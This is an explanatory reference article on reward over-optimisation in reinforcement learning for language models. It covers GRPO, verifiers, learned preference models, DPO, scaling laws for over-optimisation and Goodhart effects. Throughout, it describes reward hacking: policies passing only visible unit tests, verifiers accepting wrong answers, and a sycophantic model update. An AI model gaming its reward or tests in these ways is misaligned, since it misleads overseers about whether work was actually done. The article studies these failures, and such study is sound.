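# Which rewards can be over-optimised in reinforcement learning, and which keep paying for more compute

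## What it means to over-optimise a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it to turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. The reward is almost always a stand-in for what the developers want. With enough training on a flawed stand-in, a model's score can keep rising while its work gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and some rewards seem far more prone to it than others.

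### One step of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this probability distribution, for the model in training, the *policy*. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities.

One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 responses in all. Every response i received a reward r_i, which the algorithm converted into an *advantage*:

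A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm then updated the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how far each update could go.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses to a question get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) drops such questions from the batch. It also permanently removes any question that the policy already gets right at least 90% of the time, so fewer questions remain as the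 policy improves.

This calculation uses only the rewards and the limits on step size. A response that gets a reward of 1 through a trick receives the same +1.73 as one that gets it legitimately.

### Where the score comes from

For many tasks no program can tell a good response from a bad one. Developers then collect comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two responses and picks the better, and train a network to predict the picks. This network is a *learned preference model*. The usual version, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

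P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

A response that scores one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores two points above should win about 88%. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the judges' choices. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the formula sets no maximum score for a policy to reach.

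The other main source of reward is a *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a response. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In one of Lambert's examples, the policy must find the sum of the primes below 20 and put its final answer in a box, and a short program checks whether the box contains 77. In the other, the policy must write a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier checks that the function returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10.

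A function that returns n when n is below 2, and 55 for everything else, passes those three tests but is useless. It is an *accepted error*, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Lambert recalls that he and his colleagues first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed the name because a coding problem may have many correct programs, so there is only a function that checks them, not a single true answer to compare them with. The change also made sense because a check can be wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) collects cases: model judges that accept strings of non-word symbols, test suites that accept programs written to pass only the visible tests, and answer checkers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning.

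### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The economist Charles Goodhart gave a general warning about using one for the other: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the later paraphrase, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

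*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a verifier that accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and let q, the *hacked share*, be the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The proxy reward is p, and the true reward, correctness, is p(1 − q). p and q can rise together. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic comes from the paper.

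| Stage of training | Accepted (p) | Hacked share (q) | Correct, p(1 − q) | Accepted errors, pq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 36% | 4% |
| Middle | 80% | 30% | 56% | 24% |
| Late | 90% | 50% | 45% | 45% |

From start to middle, accepted errors grow sixfold. There is plenty of *reward hacking* here, meaning behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the task, and yet the model also solves many more problems than before. From middle to late, acceptance rises by ten points while correctness falls by eleven. That stretch is over-optimisation: the proxy still rises and the true reward falls. (Moya and colleagues treat this divergence as the signature of reward hacking, which is common usage, but the two ideas are worth keeping apart. Hacking is something a policy does. Over-optimisation is what happens to the total.)

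### Four shapes

As training compute grows, the true reward can do one of four things. It can keep rising across the whole range tested. It can *saturate*, so that more compute barely improves it but does no harm. It can rise and then fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured with learned preference models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Or it can *collapse*, falling back to the level of the untrained policy and then below it. Gao and colleagues note that their fitted curves, extrapolated to the limit, imply an unbounded loss of true reward. With a verifier the loss is bounded, because correctness cannot drop below zero, and collapse would mean that nearly all the responses the verifier accepts are wrong.

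A run can also fail because training becomes unstable. Khatri and colleagues found that this happened with some training recipes after a few thousand GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). When instability lowers the proxy along with everything else, the run is broken, but its reward may have been sound.

Much of the disagreement about these shapes comes from confusing two claims. The first, which this reference calls *monotone gain*, is that the true reward never falls. The second, which is much stronger, is that the true reward never flattens. On a fixed set of tasks, the second claim must eventually fail, because no model can solve more than 100% of them. A curve that keeps rising towards a ceiling of 61% satisfies the first claim but not the second.

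Lambert writes that models are "robust to over-optimization" when the reward is a checked mathematics answer or a unit test, and he calls over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned preference model. Both remarks are about whether performance eventually falls. Khatri and colleagues fit S-shaped curves with a ceiling to runs on checked answers, and the ceiling describes where performance levels off. These claims are compatible because performance can level off without falling. A flattening curve is therefore not evidence that the model is cheating, nor does a long climb show that there is no ceiling.

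### Three curves

Reports of training runs show graphs of "reward" that mean quite different things.

Reward on the training prompts is the easiest curve to plot. Developers can use it to check whether the optimiser works, but it can also rise because the policy has memorised answers to those prompts.

A better graph shows the same verifier's reward on prompts that the developers kept out of training. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems from a mathematics collection of about 53,000 and had the policy attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps. If the training curve rises while this held-out curve falls, the policy has *overfitted*, meaning that it has learned the training examples rather than the skill. Both curves measure the same thing on different data. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, in which the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on new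 prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy was the wrong thing to measure. A policy that has learned to fool a three-test verifier will fool it on new problems too, so the held-out curve will also rise.

Only a curve of the true reward can show over-optimisation. Moya and colleagues prove this for verifiers by comparing two worlds with the same prompts, verifier and training algorithm. In one, every accepted response is correct; in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so the complete training record, including parameters and gradients, has the same probability distribution. Any test based on that record will therefore flag errors equally often in both worlds. Scoring a held-out set with the same verifier does not help, because it only adds more of that verifier's verdicts.

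Drawing the true-reward curve therefore requires outside information. Gao and colleagues treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and used those as proxies. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) starts with a program that can score the reasoning exactly, then weakens it in known ways. Moya and colleagues use audits, in which a trusted check reveals whether an accepted response is correct. In commercial practice, the outside information sometimes comes from users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised and agreed with almost anything people told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

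Benchmark scores don't fit neatly into any one of the three curves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition used as a fresh test, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This test is also marked by a program that compares final answers. The score is therefore close to the true reward if the designer wants correct answers, but it is another proxy if the designer wants valid proofs. The same run could in principle be a steady gain by the first standard and over-optimised by the second, so a claim about over-optimisation means little unless it specifies the true reward. A disappointing benchmark score doesn't establish over-optimisation by itself. In the small-batch runs of Khatri and colleagues, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-out reward kept rising. Poor transfer to unfamiliar problems would explain that even if the checker had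 accepted no errors.

### Measures of optimisation

"More optimisation" needs a unit, and the literature uses at least three.

Training steps are the simplest measure, but the amount of compute in a step varies. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps in 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 13.5 GPU-hours per step. They trained a larger model of a different design for 7,100 steps in 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 7 per step. Compute per step can also change within a run. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length after step 8,200 of 10,400.

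GPU-hours measure how much compute the developers use, which is what matters to anyone deciding whether to continue. They are a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, since an inefficient recipe can use many hours and barely change the policy.

*KL divergence* measures how far training has moved the policy. For each response the trained policy writes, we divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, so it is zero for an unchanged policy. It is measured in nats. At one nat, the trained policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the starting policy.

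KL divergence is convenient because it also applies to *best-of-n*, which optimises a reward without any training by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 6 nats and the best of 60,000 about 10. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, or the same damage, and that without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can change a lot in ways that affect no reward, such as phrasing, and a small, targeted shift can also change its behaviour drastically. They conclude that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare different methods.

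Long runs with verifiers often don't track the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Khatri and colleagues included no KL term in their training objective. DeepSeek penalised divergence from a reference policy, but replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not track the distance from the initial policy.

The best-known contrast in the field is harder to interpret than it looks because the two graphs share neither axis. Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against KL divergence and saw it rise and then fall. Khatri and colleagues plotted held-out proxy reward against GPU-hours and saw it rise and then level off. DeepSeek's own practice is better evidence of a real difference. DeepSeek trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, but when it later added a learned preference reward, it used that reward only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step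 stage because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. However, the tasks differed as well as the rewards.

As training compute grows for a given starting policy, supply of tasks, training method, proxy reward and stated true reward, does the true reward ever fall while the proxy is still rising? If not, where does it level off, and which properties of the reward, the policy and the tasks determine that level?

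## How learned preference models are over-optimised

Researchers had often seen policies over-optimise learned preference models before 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully. Later studies have mostly tested or extended their two formulas.

### A model in place of human judges

Plotting true reward over the course of training takes many judgements, because someone has to score responses at every stage and the differences between stages are small. Human judgements at that scale are expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward.

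The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

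One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy. Among 100, the highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado. The top answer's proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

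### Where the curve turns

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold reward follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly optimisation raises the true reward at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

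The score peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd.

Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only as points on graphs, so the values in this example are illustrative. Take best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.16:

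| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 196 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, most of the gain comes from the first hundred samples, and drawing more than the optimal number does little harm. Erasing the gain would take 196 billion samples, far more than anyone will draw, so in practice the main risk is wasted computation.

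Reinforcement learning has no such protection. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 (20 nats) and returns to zero when d is about 12.2 (148 nats). In the formula, the gain always returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak's d, whatever the coefficients. Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that is at its best at step 1,000 would be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700, if the formula still holds there. A developer who evaluated only the final model could easily conclude that the reward was useless, when the mistake was to keep training. The peak's position is also very sensitive to β, because it depends on β through an exponent. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106.

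### The same curve without a reward model

A plausible cause of over-optimisation is the separate reward network, which has to score responses unlike any in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) studies methods that don't use one, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each comparison, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of a reference policy. A constant controls how close the policy stays to that reference.

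Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of constraint. As the true reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

All three methods produced the same hump. Under loose constraints, the largest models mostly did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse. They had not yet seen most of the comparisons, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. The reinforcement learning formula, with win rates in place of gold scores, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results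 don't show which of those two is right.

The fall happens because the comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C never appears in the data. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, a policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 5% each and puts 90% on C. C may be a terrible response, but nothing in the training data discourages it. Rafailov and colleagues also ran the three methods on a small artificial problem with a single preference, and all three moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

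A separate reward model introduces the same weakness indirectly. It must score every response that nobody judged, and training shifts the policy towards those it scores too highly.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models give a higher and later peak. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for all proxies, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) saw similar benefits in creative writing, using language models that read two stories and write a verdict as reward models. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used each judge to train policies by a form of DPO that keeps generating fresh pairs. The 14-billion-parameter judge worked best for a 4-billion-parameter policy, so a reward model can usefully be larger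 than the policy it trains.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set seems to be an unreliable guide to how much optimisation it can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence of a link, in that proxies with equal test loss tended to be about equally robust. Raychev and colleagues later compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test pairs at every size, yet the judges that answer at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge was a better reward at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found no relation, among models of the same size, between how accurately a model ranked the comparisons and how good its summaries were. A plausible reason is that the test pairs are ordinary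 responses, while optimisation moves the policy towards unusual ones. Raychev and colleagues did not establish that mechanism, and their two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.

More preference data also helps, if the comparisons are new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance, whatever their size. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

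The effect of policy size is more contested. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and Raychev and colleagues saw larger policies peak sooner when trained with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the runs ended, around step 460. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies simply scored higher. These peaks are measured in steps rather than KL divergence, so they need not contradict Gao and colleagues' results, but they make it unsafe to assume that more capable policies take as long as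 weaker ones to exploit a flawed reward.

(Rafailov and colleagues report that their largest models were the least prone to over-optimisation and their smallest went wrong almost immediately. In their methods one network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model.)

The usual safeguard against over-optimisation is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to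 their training settings, and they could not explain why the limit on step size built into their algorithm seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

If a penalty works like early stopping, a strong one can have the same effect as stopping too early. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of constraint, and the gold judge preferred the writing produced under the weakest. That policy's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, peaked at 1,122, compared with 357 for the policy under the strongest constraint. By their smoothed estimates, even the weakly constrained policy had moved less than one nat, so both policies were probably still on the rising side of the curve.

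### Length as an exploited feature

Answer length illustrates how a nearly correct proxy can fail. If longer answers were usually better among the responses that people compared, a reward model can learn that longer is better. Optimisation then pushes the policy to write answers so long that this rule no longer holds, but the reward model keeps scoring them higher. Gao and colleagues present this mechanism as hypothetical, but add that in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

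Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length alone explains the variation in a DPO model's implicit reward on held-out prompts. Length explained more of it in smaller models and in models under a tight KL constraint. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from its reference model, learns the simplest features first. If so, a tight constraint has a drawback, because the policy uses up the small change it is allowed on length before it learns anything subtler.

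When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty, performance still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply than before. Under tight constraints, the model trained with the penalty also did worse than the one trained without it. Developers notice length because it is easy to measure, but a policy that can no longer exploit length can still exploit other features.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

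Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no formula for its effect as tidy as the one for reward-model size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived such a formula from a simple model.

Imagine a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. (This p has nothing to do with the acceptance rate in the previous section.) Judges compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards. The starting policy picks a relevant response without regard to its reward. A trained policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, as long as its average KL divergence from the starting policy is no more than K nats. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

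σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives two upper bounds on the gain and uses the smaller one. The first bound comes from the divergence. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality about probability distributions implies that a policy within K nats of the starting policy can raise the mean by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Raising the mean by x standard deviations therefore requires at least x²/2 nats, so doubling the gain quadruples the minimum divergence.

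The other bound comes from the amount of data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and on average only a fraction p of those are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so its expected reward from choosing one is at most the mean μ. Even a policy with access to the exact reward of every response in the comparisons could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from the bell curve. The expected advantage of that best draw over the mean is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), which grows very slowly with M.

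If judges compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, they get a complete ranking of that set. For large K and M, choosing from the top of the ranking gives a gain of about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). This is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound, because log √M is half of log M.

If p is 0.01, then with 300,000 comparisons 2pM is 6,000 and the data bound is about 4.2σ. With 3 million comparisons, the bound is about 4.7σ. Ten times as much data therefore raises the bound by about half a standard deviation, and the next factor of ten would add slightly less. The bound depends only on the product pM, so making each comparison relevant to ten times as many prompts would raise it by the same amount.

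The formula also gives a limit on how far a dataset justifies moving the policy. The two bounds meet when K equals log(1 + 2pM), which is 8.7 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 11.0 nats for 3 million. Beyond that point, more divergence cannot raise the ceiling, however much compute the developer has. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

This limit predicts that true reward will level off rather than fall. To prove that their bound is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. Responses that nobody compared get the average score. The expected proxy reward therefore always equals the expected true reward, so one cannot rise while the other falls. A real reward model extrapolates to unfamiliar responses and scores some of them far too high. The data limit how high true reward can go,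 and extrapolation errors determine whether it stays there or falls.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any number of samples. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80% for a linear fit in √M and 57% for one in M.

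So gains from data are certainly slow, but the square root is harder to confirm. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which is not statistically different from the square-root fit, because √(log M) and log M follow almost the same course over this range. The square root did fit better for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so 600 comparisons covered only two prompts. Their curve therefore reflects more varied prompts as much as more comparisons. The results held up when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the samples that approximates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, and when the gold scores were not normally distributed. They did not train any policies, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

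### When the judges are wrong

In these experiments the gold judge is right by definition. Real comparisons come from people, who sometimes pick a response that is not what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and give the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A proxy that predicted those human judges perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for this, and comparing its scores with their judgements would not have revealed the problem.

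Random labelling errors seem to have little effect on how the gains grow with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues repeated their tests with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the worse response sometimes won, especially when the two were close. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The gains still grew at roughly the same slow rate, though the points lay further from the line. In their theory, too, this kind of noise lowers the guaranteed gain by a constant factor without changing its rate of growth.

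Consistent mistakes in human judgements don't average out as more comparisons are collected. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference datasets as biased towards verbosity. If people pick the longer answer even when it is no better, more comparisons will only teach the reward model that habit more precisely. A larger reward model will not help either, because predicting people's choices more accurately includes reproducing their bias.

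There is little direct evidence on how human errors behave under heavy optimisation, partly because human judgements are expensive to collect, which is why Gao and colleagues used a synthetic judge. Raychev and colleagues came closer to human opinion by training their gold judge on stories that Reddit users had voted on. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all of those stories, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on stories from an optimised policy. In one run, when the policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. When a judge compares only two stories and both have that opening, the repetition gives it no basis for marking either down, though anyone who read twenty would notice it.

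A different, much larger language model also chose between stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. Its choice matched the gold judge's in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold ranking.

The gold model was wrong even about the riddle on holes and water. The recovery at 30,000 samples came from a remark about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, a sponge. Best-of-n selected the sponge with 10 samples, but not at any of the larger sample sizes that Gao and colleagues list.

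## What must be true of a proxy for optimisation to be safe

In the experiments on learned preference models, true reward rises and then falls, but the results don't show which property of a proxy would have prevented the fall. Several groups have studied this question mathematically, each placing a condition on the proxy, the policy or the amount of optimisation and proving what follows. Most of this work is about scores that can take many values, so pass-or-fail rewards need separate treatment.

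### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

The strictest condition is that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *unhackable* if they meet this condition, which means they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the reward functions are *hackable*.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

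The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The policies score 0.5 and 0 on the proxy, but the owner would give them 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Their abstract requires one of the rewards to be constant, but the theorem also allows two rewards with the same ranking. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, so a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums don't rank policies identically, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a policy with adjustable probabilities can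 make that change.

Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that one can build an unhackable proxy by gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie, and stopping before any pair swaps places. The proxy then ranks the policies more coarsely than the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds an assumption missing from the original statement, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only keep the whole order, reverse it or tie everything.

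Training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so the finite case is little help, and nearly every imperfect reward for a language model is hackable in this sense. But the definition counts reversals that would never occur in training. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and call their definition arguably too strict. Judging whether a hackable proxy is safe to optimise requires knowing something about its errors or the optimiser.

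### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

The *regressional* effect comes from noise. Choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate them, so the chosen options are usually worse than their scores suggest, though still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

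In the *extremal* effect, optimisation moves into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. A reward model fitted to ordinary responses can fail in the same way on unusual ones.

The *causal* Goodhart effect arises when someone changes a feature that accompanies the goal without causing it. A learned preference for long answers is an example if, as Gao and colleagues suggest, being informative makes answers both longer and better.

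The *adversarial* effect requires another agent with its own aims, such as the people who supposedly bred cobras in colonial India to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for models that could.

### Independent noise

Regressional error is the easiest to analyse. Let the true reward V and the error X be independent, normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The proxy is U = V + X. Since V and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score:

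E[V | U = u] = u/2

A response that scores 6 on the proxy has an expected true reward of 3, and one that scores 10 has an expected true reward of 5. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising as the proxy score does.

The same holds for a trained policy. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(λU) and rescales, where λ grows as the penalty weakens. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, this raises the average true reward by λσ² and the average proxy reward by 2λσ², at a divergence K of λ²σ² nats. The true gain is therefore σ√K. A perfect proxy would give σ√(2K), so noise as large as the signal reduces the gain by about 29% at every divergence. In this model the true reward rises linearly with √K, but the curves that Gao and colleagues measured level off and then fall, so independent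 normal noise can't fully explain them.

What could bend the curve? Differentiating the average true reward with respect to λ gives a simple answer:

slope of E[V] = covariance of V and U under the current policy

True reward V starts to fall when its covariance with the proxy score turns negative, meaning that the higher-scoring responses among those the policy now writes tend to be worse. If the proxy's error X is independent of V, this covariance equals the variance of V, which is never negative. So independent error with any distribution can slow the rise in true reward under this ideal optimiser but can't reverse it, provided the average of e^(λX) is finite.

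*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a compatible result by splitting a flawed reward into true and spurious parts. The spurious part adds a factor to the reweighting. This factor depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality, and it can dominate as the penalty weakens. In one two-point example, training lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

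### Heavy-tailed error

The average of e^(λX) is infinite when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL penalty can fail in this case. Suppose the proxy has mean zero and a heavy tail under the starting policy, and let P(t) be the probability of a score above t.

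1. Choose a target gain c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, without changing their proportions, and scale down the rest.
2. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average. For large t, the average proxy gain is at least about c.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(t)).
4. Because the tail is heavy, log(1/P(t)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, however small. As t grows, the divergence therefore shrinks to zero.
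5. The target c was arbitrary, so some policies have as much proxy reward as one likes at almost no divergence.
6. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence must have almost the same average true reward as the starting policy. All of the gain is error.

If P(t) = 1/t³, t = 10,000 and c = 10, the new policy writes a response scoring above t once in a thousand times, where the old policy wrote one once in a trillion. This raises the average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the old policy of about 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, P(t) = e^(−t), the same change would raise the average by about 10, with a divergence of about 10 nats. With a standard normal tail, the divergence would be about 50,000 nats.

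Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selecting responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to its starting value if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, because a huge score then nearly always comes from a huge error. The average true reward grows without limit if the error's tail falls off very fast, as a normal tail does, and the true reward has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that normally distributed errors do little harm. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores.

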